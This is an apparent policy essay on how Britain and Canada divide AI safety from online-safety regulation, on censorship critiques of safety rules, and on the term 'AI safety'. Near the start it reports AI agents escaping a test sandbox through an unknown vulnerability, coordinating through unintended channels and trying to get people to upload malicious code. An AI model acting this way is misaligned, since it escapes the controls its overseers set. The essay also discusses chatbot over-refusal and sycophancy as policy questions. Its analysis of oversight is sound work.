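Parliament's committees have had to adapt too. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. It addressed the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The November report that called the institute "not a regulator" came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which formally examines the business department, although the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office.

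### The statements of 7 and 8 September

Two ministerial statements, made a day apart, show how the new division works. In the first, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In one, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

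Narayan stressed that all of this happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. But he warned that the risk to "public safety and national security" could be significant if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them.

The next day the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that about 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In June the government had given technology companies three months to plan how to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Nandy called Apple's and Google's proposals a step in the right direction but too small for the scale of the problem.

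| | 7 September | 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister, Cabinet Office | Lisa Nandy, culture secretary, DCMS |
| Risk | AI agents that exceed their limits, and what more capable ones might do | Grooming, coercion and blackmail of children over sexual images |
| Main bodies named | AI Security Institute; National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Home Office; Apple and Google; Internet Watch Foundation |
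| Main remedies | £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to AI agent incidents; security guidance; a cyber security bill | A law requiring protections built into devices; a requirement for apps used by children to block nudity |

Nandy planned to compel companies to act, though she would reconsider the law on devices if the companies acted first. Narayan relied mostly on spending and advice. He cited the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was meant to make critical services such as hospitals and energy companies manage cyber threats. The bill would help a hospital defend itself against an escaped agent but, as he described it, would not require the agent's developer to contain the agent. The amendment that the government tabled in October may go further.

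This contrast probably has little to do with the word "safety". Abuse images are already illegal, and the government knows which companies make the phones. With frontier AI, the government still depends on developers' goodwill for any access to their models, so it has a reason to avoid threatening them.

Narayan didn't mention Ofcom, and Nandy mentioned neither Ofcom nor AI in her opening statement. Neither minister discussed chatbots that give children dangerous advice, a harm that falls between their briefs. This is weak evidence of neglect, because each was speaking about something narrower that day. Nandy's rule for apps could also affect AI without naming it, because a chatbot that can make nude images is an app that children use.

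MPs went straight from Nandy's statement to a separate motion on "Artificial superintelligence", according to UK Parliament's list of business (2026). The motion was for Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

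### Was it a mistake to split them?

The government justifies moving online safety by arguing that the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have dissolved, so one department should oversee them all. Two departments shared oversight of Ofcom until July. Now one department oversees it and will also take the social media ban for under-16s through Parliament. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, treats the reorganisation as a chance to deal better with information threats, although it reports a good deal of criticism.

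The argument for moving responsibility for AI is that AI affects every department and needs the prime minister's attention. Burnham gave Narayan the right to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member. He told MPs on 9 September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government.

Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, calls the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Dunlop argues that AI is too broad and badly defined to divide neatly. DSIT could consider it "in the round", whereas the AI minister now works across two departments. Reorganisations can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. A consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

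Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, liked the aim of spreading technology policy across government. But she warned that abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) could fragment that policy and overload departments that lack the capacity to handle it (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

These critics worried mainly about economic policy and digital public services, and said little about whether any department would now be responsible for a harmful chatbot. DSIT's own record on that question is mixed. In early 2024, when DSIT held both briefs, a House of Lords committee complained that British policy on large language models had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and societal risks, according to SCL, a society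 for technology lawyers. Closed companion chatbots stayed outside the Online Safety Act throughout DSIT's existence.

But DSIT did help to close that gap. Parliament passed section 216A, which lets ministers write rules for AI services, while DSIT was still in charge. To write those rules well, officials need to know both how Ofcom enforces the Act and what developers can realistically make a model refuse. The officials who deal with Ofcom are now in DCMS, and the institute's testers are in the Cabinet Office. They can still work together. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) was a joint announcement on 12 October by the Cabinet Office, the institute, the NCSC and DCMS.

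The split therefore looks reasonable for social media but less so for chatbots. The first test will be the progress report or draft regulations under section 216A, due by the end of December.

### Mistaking one body for another

On 9 September 2026 the Press Association, a British news agency, reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from "the UK's AI Safety Institute", a name the institute had dropped 19 months earlier. The story, which AJ Bell republished as *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, calls Narayan the "AI safety minister" and then quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson who uses the institute's correct name. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* also used the old name when it reported the institute's move.

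The slips did no obvious damage. The Press Association described the institute's work accurately, and a reader who searched for the old name would probably find the right body. "AI safety minister" is a little more misleading, because Narayan had been the minister for online safety until July. A reader who half remembered his old title might write to him about a child's chatbot and have to wait for another department to reply.

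Misunderstanding a body's powers would be a more serious mistake. Someone who thought the AI Security Institute had Ofcom's powers might assume that any model on sale had passed an official inspection. The business committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, but it did so to explain a gap in the law and didn't report that anyone had made this mistake.

### Answering with a rule about something else

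In April 2026 an MP asked the government whether it saw merit in requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with "dangerous offensive capabilities". In a written answer of 28 April, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", then described the institute's role in gathering evidence about the risks.

Under regulation at the point of use, each field's regulator checks how people use AI in that field. A medical regulator, for example, can judge a device that reads scans. This is a sensible way to deal with most AI, but it starts after a company has built the system, and the MP had asked about an earlier stage. The phrase "the vast majority" allows for exceptions, and a system built for attack is an obvious candidate.

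Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a similar answer on 10 November when a reporter asked whether there were enough safeguards on AI. Jäger (2026) reports in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* that Solomon began with medical devices, which need approval before sale. He then acknowledged the "alignment problem", which he described as a system that "goes rogue" and does something people don't expect. His first examples of a domestic response were a right to have personal data deleted, the removal of deepfakes, and an end to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about customers to set individual prices.

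None of those laws would stop a model from going rogue. Solomon had introduced them by saying that his priority was "Canadian safety and the safety of our kids, ourselves, our privacy, and our data", a phrase broad enough to connect almost any law to almost any risk. If he had said no more, this would be a clear case of presenting laws about one risk as a response to another.

But he went on to say that Canada had put another $50 million into its AI Safety Institute for work including model testing and incident reporting, and that it was working with the UK on alignment. Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had also proposed an international board to help countries cooperate on testing and releasing models. Canada and Germany had invested $150 million in a project by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to build AI designed to be incapable of going rogue. These measures do address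 the question, whether or not they are enough.

The consultancy Bergamini Policy criticised Solomon for a similar answer about researchers who had resigned over the dangers of AI. It argued that the Canadian government had responded to a warning about loss of control with "data protection, public education and voluntary industry commitments". The criticism is fair about the privacy law and digital literacy programmes he cited, but less so about the safety research on the same list.

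British claims about the Online Safety Act carry a similar risk. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a Lords committee that the Act covers chatbots, which is true of many of them. A parent who heard only this could easily assume that the Act covers the chatbot on their child's phone. Dawes had been more cautious in July 2025, when she told the BBC that some forms of AI "may not" be covered, as Quinn reported for DIGIT. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that the Commons science committee called the Act "already out of date" that same month because it failed to deal adequately with generative AI, and that the government disputed this finding.

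### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The shooter evaded the ban by using a second account.

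Deciding when to report a user is ordinary trust and safety work. It depends on how the company sets its threshold, who reviews flagged conversations, and how it balances users' privacy against the risk of an attack. Testing what the underlying model can do would reveal little about these choices.

Solomon nevertheless took charge and turned to Canada's AI Safety Institute. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reports that after he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March, his office announced that he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise him. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* describes a different task that fits the problem much better. In its account, the institute would examine a report by OpenAI on its new systems for identifying "high-risk offenders and repeat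 policy violators".

It is also unclear how much the institute saw. On 10 April, Solomon said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). But on 30 April, Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that the institute was still working with OpenAI to obtain access. The accounts conflict unless they refer to different material. The institute does not appear to have published its findings.

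Canada had no online-safety regulator, which explains this better than the idea that the government mistook an AI safety institute for one. Owen and Hayes (2026), who work on media and technology policy at McGill University, made this point two weeks after the shooting in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller. They wrote that a regulator with power over chatbots would already have known how OpenAI flagged conversations and when it called the police. Without one, Solomon had to summon the company's executives to find out.

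Asking the institute was a reasonable stopgap, since it was at least a public body with technical staff. It could advise on whether a detection system worked as OpenAI described. But Owen and Hayes wanted public rules to settle how dangerous a conversation must be before a company reports it, which is a question about privacy and policing.

### Harms that no one covers

Owen and Hayes also give the clearest account of a harm that neither of two offices covered. Canada had left online harms to the culture ministry and AI to Solomon, with separate timetables for legislation. Owen and Hayes warned that this left "a widening gap that companies are already falling through". Chatbots posed many of the same risks as social media, but no Canadian regulatory framework covered them.

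According to Open Canada, Canada's earlier online harms bill, C-63, explicitly excluded AI chatbots, and Parliament never passed it. When Solomon discussed its promised successor in April 2026, he did not directly say whether it would cover chatbots. The Logic reported that the national AI strategy released in June had few measures on online harms because the government was leaving children's safety to a separate bill.

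Still, none of this shows that each ministry believed the other was dealing with chatbots. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, addressed the company's letter about the shooting to Solomon and copied in the ministers for public safety, justice and culture. The ministers knew they shared the problem. According to The Logic, they had threatened to impose changes on OpenAI through forthcoming bills on privacy and online harms. Owen and Hayes mention another reason for the delay, Ottawa's reluctance to regulate American companies while trade relations with the United States were difficult.

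The government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. The Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* calls it the first Canadian bill to put direct safety duties on chatbots. The bill would require chatbot makers to act responsibly and to have a protocol for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. In November Solomon still spoke of Canada setting up the new regulator.

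Britain's gaps come more from Parliament's choices than from offices misunderstanding each other. Ofcom had said publicly that closed companion chatbots were outside its powers. Legal falsehoods told to adults are another gap, because ministers dropped the duties that might have covered them. DCMS is now responsible for misinformation policy, but neither Ofcom nor the AI Security Institute can make a company act on such falsehoods.

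The July split creates a new way for the misunderstanding to arise. If a companion chatbot made teenagers dependent on it without saying anything illegal, DCMS officials might treat this as a problem with how the developer trained the model, and Cabinet Office officials as an online safety problem. The business committee asked the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws on AI will work together. A useful strategy would name the department responsible for cases like this.

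### Confusion over words and overlap in the work

Sometimes people use "safety" for both fields because the work is the same. In June the Canadian Press ran a story about Bill C-34 headlined *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). It quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who thought the bill's effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted more on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. How a developer trains a model affects how much it flatters, and flattery can harm a lonely teenager, so experts in either field could reasonably comment.

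An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy combines online safety and AI safety in one test. Researchers attacked four companies' chatbots in long conversations, much as an AI safety institute would, but looked for the harms listed in Canada's online-safety bill. In about one in three attacks, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it.

One way to tell a confusion over words from an overlap in duties is to ask whether a different name would have prevented the problem. It would have prevented the Press Association's slip, which depended entirely on a name. But a different name for Canada's institute would not have given Solomon a regulator to ask about Tumbler Ridge or brought chatbots into Bill C-63. Solomon's answer in November is harder to classify, because a minister who wants to mention popular laws can do that whatever the question is called.

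None of these cases isolates the effect of the shared word. An experiment could test it by giving randomly assigned groups the same description of a government body under different names, such as "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute". Researchers would ask each group what the body does, whether it can fine a company, and whom to contact about a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm. If the groups gave different answers, the name would be the cause. If most people in every group chose the wrong body, a clear place to take complaints would help them more than a new name.

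## The charge that safety rules are censorship

Some critics regard online-safety law and AI safety as the same project. They say online-safety law makes companies take down lawful speech, and AI safety would similarly restrict what a model may write. Senior members of the Trump administration agree about online-safety law and partly agree about AI safety, and the administration has acted against European regulators and campaigners for this reason. The charge has some force against online-safety law and certain filters on AI models, but almost none against testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

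### Andreessen's comparison with social media

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, drew the comparison early, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He claims a "front row seat" at the social media "trust and safety" wars. He concedes that no country allows all speech and that nearly every society rejects child abuse images and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, governments and campaigners press it to remove more and more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He expects the same people to bring their demands about hate speech and misinformation to AI, where he thinks the stakes will be higher because AI will probably run so much else.

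Andreessen uses "AI safety" to mean the fear that AI will kill everyone, and "AI alignment" to mean the effort to stop it producing harmful speech. Researchers generally use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, which includes much of the work on loss of control. A reader who applied Andreessen's definition to that research would mistake it for speech policing. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, doubted that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes on social media.

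Rules on illegal material have in some places expanded to cover lawful material, but this is not inevitable. Australia began with rules on illegal material and then added codes on material that is lawful for adults. In Britain, determined opposition forced ministers to drop planned duties on content that is lawful but harmful to adults.

Andreessen makes a different argument about weapons and hacking. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but would rely on existing criminal law and on AI built for defence. He rejects the idea that AI could turn on people, because he thinks software has no goals, and he asks those who believe it for a testable hypothesis. That dispute is about evidence, and the institutes' tests of whether agents overstep their limits partly address it.

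The censorship argument takes up only one of the five sections on risk in Marc Andreessen's essay, but Fortune put it in the headline of *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). Four months later, Andreessen grouped online safety and AI safety together in his next manifesto. Its list of "bad ideas", quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), includes "existential risk" and "trust and safety", along with sustainability and tech ethics.

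### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He complained that American companies had to deal with the Digital Services Act (DSA) and its rules on "taking down content and policing so called misinformation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*.

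"Protecting a child from an online predator is one thing", he also said in remarks quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), and keeping an adult from an opinion that a government calls disinformation is another. This is a significant concession, since it leaves room for most of the UK's rules on grooming and child abuse images. The distinction is less helpful for judging a law that hides pro-anorexia videos from a 13-year-old and makes adults prove their age to watch them.

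On AI itself, Vance wanted models free from ideological bias and said American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group that supported the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. But Hodges (2025), another admirer, records his remark that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window". Vance's main complaint about AI safety was that too much caution would hold back innovation. He directed the censorship complaint at the DSA and at biased models, not at safety measures such as pathogen tests.

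### The House Judiciary Committee's evidence

The most detailed version of the charge comes from Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan. To prepare *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025), they subpoenaed nine technology companies for their communications with foreign governments. They added OpenAI that November, ten months before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) explains how a European law could restrict what Americans post. Large platforms write one set of content rules for the whole world because enforcing different rules in each country is expensive, requires knowing where each user is, and fails when people disguise their location. So if the European Commission persuades a platform to change its rules, the change also applies in the United States.

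TikTok's internal documents are the committee's best support for this. They describe a 2024 update to the company's global rules as "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA, and the new rules covered lawful speech such as "misinformation that undermines public trust". The committee also found a 2023 handbook for moderators, from a forum run by the Commission, that discusses "populist rhetoric" and "political satire". The committee's summary plays down the handbook's focus on borderline content linked to violent extremism, but much of what the handbook covers is lawful.

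These documents show that a European law can affect what Americans post, but not that this is inevitable. Platforms often block material by country, as X did with some of Grok's images, so a single global rule is partly a company's choice to save money. The TikTok documents also do not show whether the Commission asked for those particular rules or TikTok's lawyers were being cautious.

The committee also cites a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton warned that "spillovers" into the EU could lead to measures against the company. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but an official had still threatened a platform over an American political interview. The committee's case is much weaker on the first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025. It presents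 the fine as the culmination of a campaign to suppress disfavoured opinions, but the Commission fined X over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising database and researchers' access to data, none of which required X to remove a post.

The committee's complaints extend to Britain and Australia. On 3 September 2025 it held a hearing on the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act, titled "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". An earlier committee report had accused foreign regulators of trying to restrict what Americans can see in the United States, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Australia's regulator, eSafety, did attempt such a restriction in 2024, when it tried to make X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere. It dropped the case after a judge refused to extend a temporary order.

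### What the regulators and their defenders reply

*Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*, by Thunder, a critic of the DSA, quotes a Commission spokesman dismissing the February 2026 allegations as "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded". The Commission's better answer is that other laws, not the DSA, define what is illegal. Ofcom's answer is that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to hide anything from people abroad.

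The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the Act to American laws on child abuse material and copyright, which also make companies remove illegal content. The comparison works for illegal posts, but it leaves out the DSA's duty on very large services to reduce systemic risks to elections and public debate, where much of the relevant speech is lawful. The Republicans have a point about that duty, although a company can meet it without deleting anything, such as by changing what its feed promotes.

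### Visas and the new Congress

The administration has done more than criticize. Techdirt's *Your Job Was Stopping CSAM?* (2025) describes a State Department policy, first reported by Reuters, of denying H-1B skilled-worker visas to people who had worked in trust and safety or fact-checking. Removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a large part of trust and safety work, so the policy could shut out people for doing what Vance had called legitimate. Techdirt considers the policy itself an act of government censorship.

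Later that December the State Department imposed visa restrictions on foreign regulators, researchers and campaigners, including Breton and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexualised images of children Grok had made. Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?*, report that a researchers' coalition is challenging the restrictions in court. They add that one of the committee's reports included unredacted correspondence identifying nearly 30 EU officials and members of civil society groups.

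The Republicans lost the House in the November 2026 elections. Jordan will lead the party's minority there from January but will lose the committee chair and its power to issue subpoenas. Jamie Raskin, the Democrat who will take over, has disputed Jordan's account of European censorship. But the White House keeps control of foreign policy and most trade policy. Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, told Jahangir and Jackson that a president weakened at home might be even tougher on the EU.

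So far the pressure has not stopped any of the three regimes from expanding. Since Vance's speech, the Commission has fined X and designated ChatGPT, the UK has taken powers over chatbots, and Australia has passed its duty of care. Governments might have moved faster without the pressure. The Commission's slow progress on Grok is consistent with that, but also with the ordinary pace of a DSA case.

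### The American Enterprise Institute on eSafety's chatbot codes

*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, criticises eSafety without using the word "censorship". It argues that Australia acted on anecdotes. The education minister had said that chatbots were bullying children and telling them to kill themselves, but the government's review of bullying, launched at the same press conference, did not mention chatbots. AEI also says nobody has established whether an AI companion is more likely than a human one to lead a child into harm.

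The article was right that there was little Australian evidence in October 2025. eSafety found the following March that children were using companion apps with weak safeguards, but it did not establish how many of them came to harm. The comparison with human companions is less useful to a regulator than one between chatbots with and without safeguards, because a company can change its safeguards.

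AEI also denies that the eSafety Commissioner is an independent regulator, describing her as a public servant who carries out a popular government policy. Courts provide some check on her, since eSafety has to persuade a court before a company pays a penalty under the codes. AEI does praise her office's advice to parents, and would clearly prefer more advice and fewer codes.

### The civil-liberties case

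Civil-liberties groups were criticising online-safety laws before the Trump administration did, and many of them oppose the administration too. One of their concerns is over-removal. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 20% chance that a post is illegal. Deleting it will be a mistake four times out of five, but a cautious company will delete it anyway, because a mistaken deletion does the company little harm and leaving up illegal posts can contribute to a large fine. The DSA reduces the problem by giving the post's author an explanation and a right to complain. When a chatbot refuses a request, there is no such author to notify, and the person who asked may never learn what a less cautious model would have answered, so excessive refusals are harder to notice.

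Age checks meant to keep children away from some lawful material may also deter adults, because the service has to check them too and they may fear a leak. This matters more for a chatbot than for a video site, because people ask chatbots about abuse, sexuality and illness. eSafety responds that services need not demand government identity documents. That helps people who have none, but services that estimate age from faces still need an image of each user's face. Requiring companies to search private conversations for new abuse material, or for signs that a child has become dependent on a chatbot, also reduces privacy.

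These groups don't necessarily accept the Republicans' account of Europe. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group in Washington, responded to the September hearing with *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, which argues that the European laws have stronger safeguards for speech than Congress supposed, and that the more serious threats to American speech are at home.

The two camps do overlap on official pressure. In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue government officials who coerce broadcasters, online services or AI providers into acting against lawful speech. The bill would also make officials' communications with those companies about users' speech more transparent, McKinney (2026) explains in *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.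 It does not appear to have become law by early December.

### How far the charge applies to AI safety

"AI safety" covers measures that affect speech in very different ways.

| Measure | What it restricts | Does the charge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can hack a network or copy itself | No speech | No |
| Keeping AI agents inside a closed test environment | The agents' access to other computers | No |
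| Delaying a model's release | Everybody's use of it, whatever their opinions | Weakly |
| Training a model to refuse help with pathogens | Some information, including some that is lawful to publish | Partly |
| Limiting a model's power to persuade people about politics | Political argument | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse hate speech or disputed claims | Opinions and claims of fact | Yes |

Refusals about pathogens are the difficult case. A filter that blocks a method for making a virus more transmissible will sometimes also block a microbiology student or a vaccine researcher, and the method may already be published in a journal. This is a restriction on content, and AI safety researchers should admit it. But it applies to anyone who asks, whatever they believe. The student can still use the chatbot to argue that virus research is too dangerous, or that the government is lying about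 it. The restriction is easier to justify than one on opinions because a single successful use of the method could kill many people, but that argument holds only if the filter stays narrow. Evaluators could check whether it does by measuring how many harmless biology questions a model refuses, and whether that number grows with each update.

Frontier-model regulation is most open to the charge of censorship when it deals with political persuasion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists "harmful manipulation" alongside weapons and loss of control, and the UK institute has measured how much models change people's political opinions. These measurements don't restrict anyone, but a rule based on them could, because where to draw the line between persuading voters and manipulating them is partly a political judgement.

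Republicans in Congress have also warned that a security agency can drift into policing speech. An undated Senate Commerce Committee document accuses CISA, the US cyber security agency, of becoming an "unaccountable censorship agency" and says officials hostile to free speech are now turning to AI. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, an article by the Republican congresswoman Hageman, makes a related complaint about public grants for AI tools that moderate speech "at scale". Drift is a fair worry with any new agency and a reason to write an institute's remit narrowly, but it does not justify stopping the institute from testing for cyber attacks. The British and American institutes also cannot order a company to change what its model says, so they have less power to censor than Ofcom or the Commission.

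### Whether the charge changed AI safety policy

US officials cited censorship as a reason for changing policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did so when he renamed the US institute in June 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the White House told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It also asked the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The institute has since reached testing agreements with more companies. The censorship charge therefore helped push social harms out of official AI safety work, while testing for dangerous capabilities grew.

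An executive order issued with the plan required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. A government can reasonably decide what it buys, but if a company trains one model for all its customers, a federal requirement could change what the chatbot says to all of them. This concern closely resembles the House committee's complaint about European law and global content rules.

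The evidence that the charge influenced Britain is mostly timing. The government renamed the UK institute three days after Vance's speech, and its statement said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Meyer thought that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, sounded much like Vance when he talked about unleashing AI and growing the economy. Three days is too short for the speech itself to have caused the change, although British officials already knew the new administration's views. The organisers of the Bletchley summit had left bias and misinformation off its agenda in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so at least part of the narrowing had other causes. The statement's reference to freedom of speech is the best evidence that the charge influenced how Britain presented the institute, but it is much weaker evidence that the charge influenced what the institute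 tests.

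## Whether the two fields should share the word

In March 2024, eleven months before Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, a committee that advises the White House held a panel discussion on what "AI safety" should cover. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that one attendee worried that if content moderation were put under the same heading as bioweapons, conservatives might dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

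There are four main proposals for what to do about the word. The first is to use "AI safety" for every kind of harm from AI. The second is to give catastrophic risk its own name, and the third is to replace "safety" with "security" or "standards". The fourth and most modest is to keep the word but always name the harm, the people at risk and the body responsible. Most of the arguments come from a dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies bias, fairness and accountability. They apply only partly to online-safety law, which also covers harms that involve no AI, such as strangers messaging children.

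### One field for every harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They defend this test through conceptual engineering, which means identifying what a concept is for and then choosing the definition that best serves that purpose.

They argue that a definition of "AI safety" should explain why the work that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and should help reduce harm. A definition can affect harm indirectly, because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and which experts politicians consult.

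Much AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models, for example on how they respond to unusual inputs or how they compute their answers. Little of this work is specifically about catastrophe, so a definition limited to catastrophic risk would exclude much of the field's core. A definition limited to safety engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether an advanced system would seek power. The projects share the aim of preventing harm, and the harms can also share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both.

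For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only projects on future catastrophes, and the third only projects that use engineering methods. The two restricted communities will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers who work on either kind of harm to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

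One worry about sharing the word is that work on preventing catastrophes would suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm.

This reply assumes that the harms can be compared, although only the more common ones have annual figures. Some funders will favour the harm that already has statistics and victims. Others will multiply a tiny probability of catastrophe by billions of deaths and fund only work on that risk. The argument supports a wide field well, but it is weaker support for ranking everything in that field on one scale.

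Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety is already a broad field. They reviewed 383 papers, most peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The few papers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) were in the smallest group.

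The review's search method made this result more likely. It included "robust" as a search term alongside "safe" and "align", and mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review acknowledges this omission. It shows that a broad field exists in the journals, but not that people who say "AI safety" usually mean all of it.

### A separate name for catastrophic risk

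Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and should have different names. Separate names make it harder to pass off one kind of work as the other. The forum post *Beware safety-washing* warns that a company can win approval by calling its product safe without making it any safer, and suggests terms such as "existential safety". If a company announces that it has doubled its safety staff, the public needs to know whether it hired content moderators or people who test whether its AI will help users with weapons.

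Each side also claims that its meaning came first. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition and that the UK then tried to narrow it. Albergotti himself says that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" to refer to catastrophic risks.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) casts doubt on both claims. It starts from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. By that definition, systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions. The concept has also widened to include milder harms, such as harm to mental wellbeing. Psychologists call this kind of widening concept creep. "Bullying", for example, once meant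 repeated, deliberate aggression towards a weaker child, and now includes shunning a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good for AI. A wider concept can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore, but it can also make the worst cases seem ordinary.

The history of the narrower names is discouraging. Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that the term lost its original focus. People then popularised "existential safety" to restore that focus. At the UK institute, where Krueger was a founding research director, a fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. "Alignment" has drifted too,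 and a researcher recently told Krueger that they did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

Yudkowsky has also promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism". Nobody is likely to mistake it for content moderation, and no company would want it in an advertisement, so its meaning is unlikely to be diluted. But it has not caught on widely, and governments are unlikely to name an institute after it. The post *Branding* argues for "AGI safety", using the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. It reports that engineers, politicians and military leaders nod when they hear "safety" but do not know what to make of "alignment". This is an impression rather than a survey finding, but it is a reason to keep "safety" in any new name.

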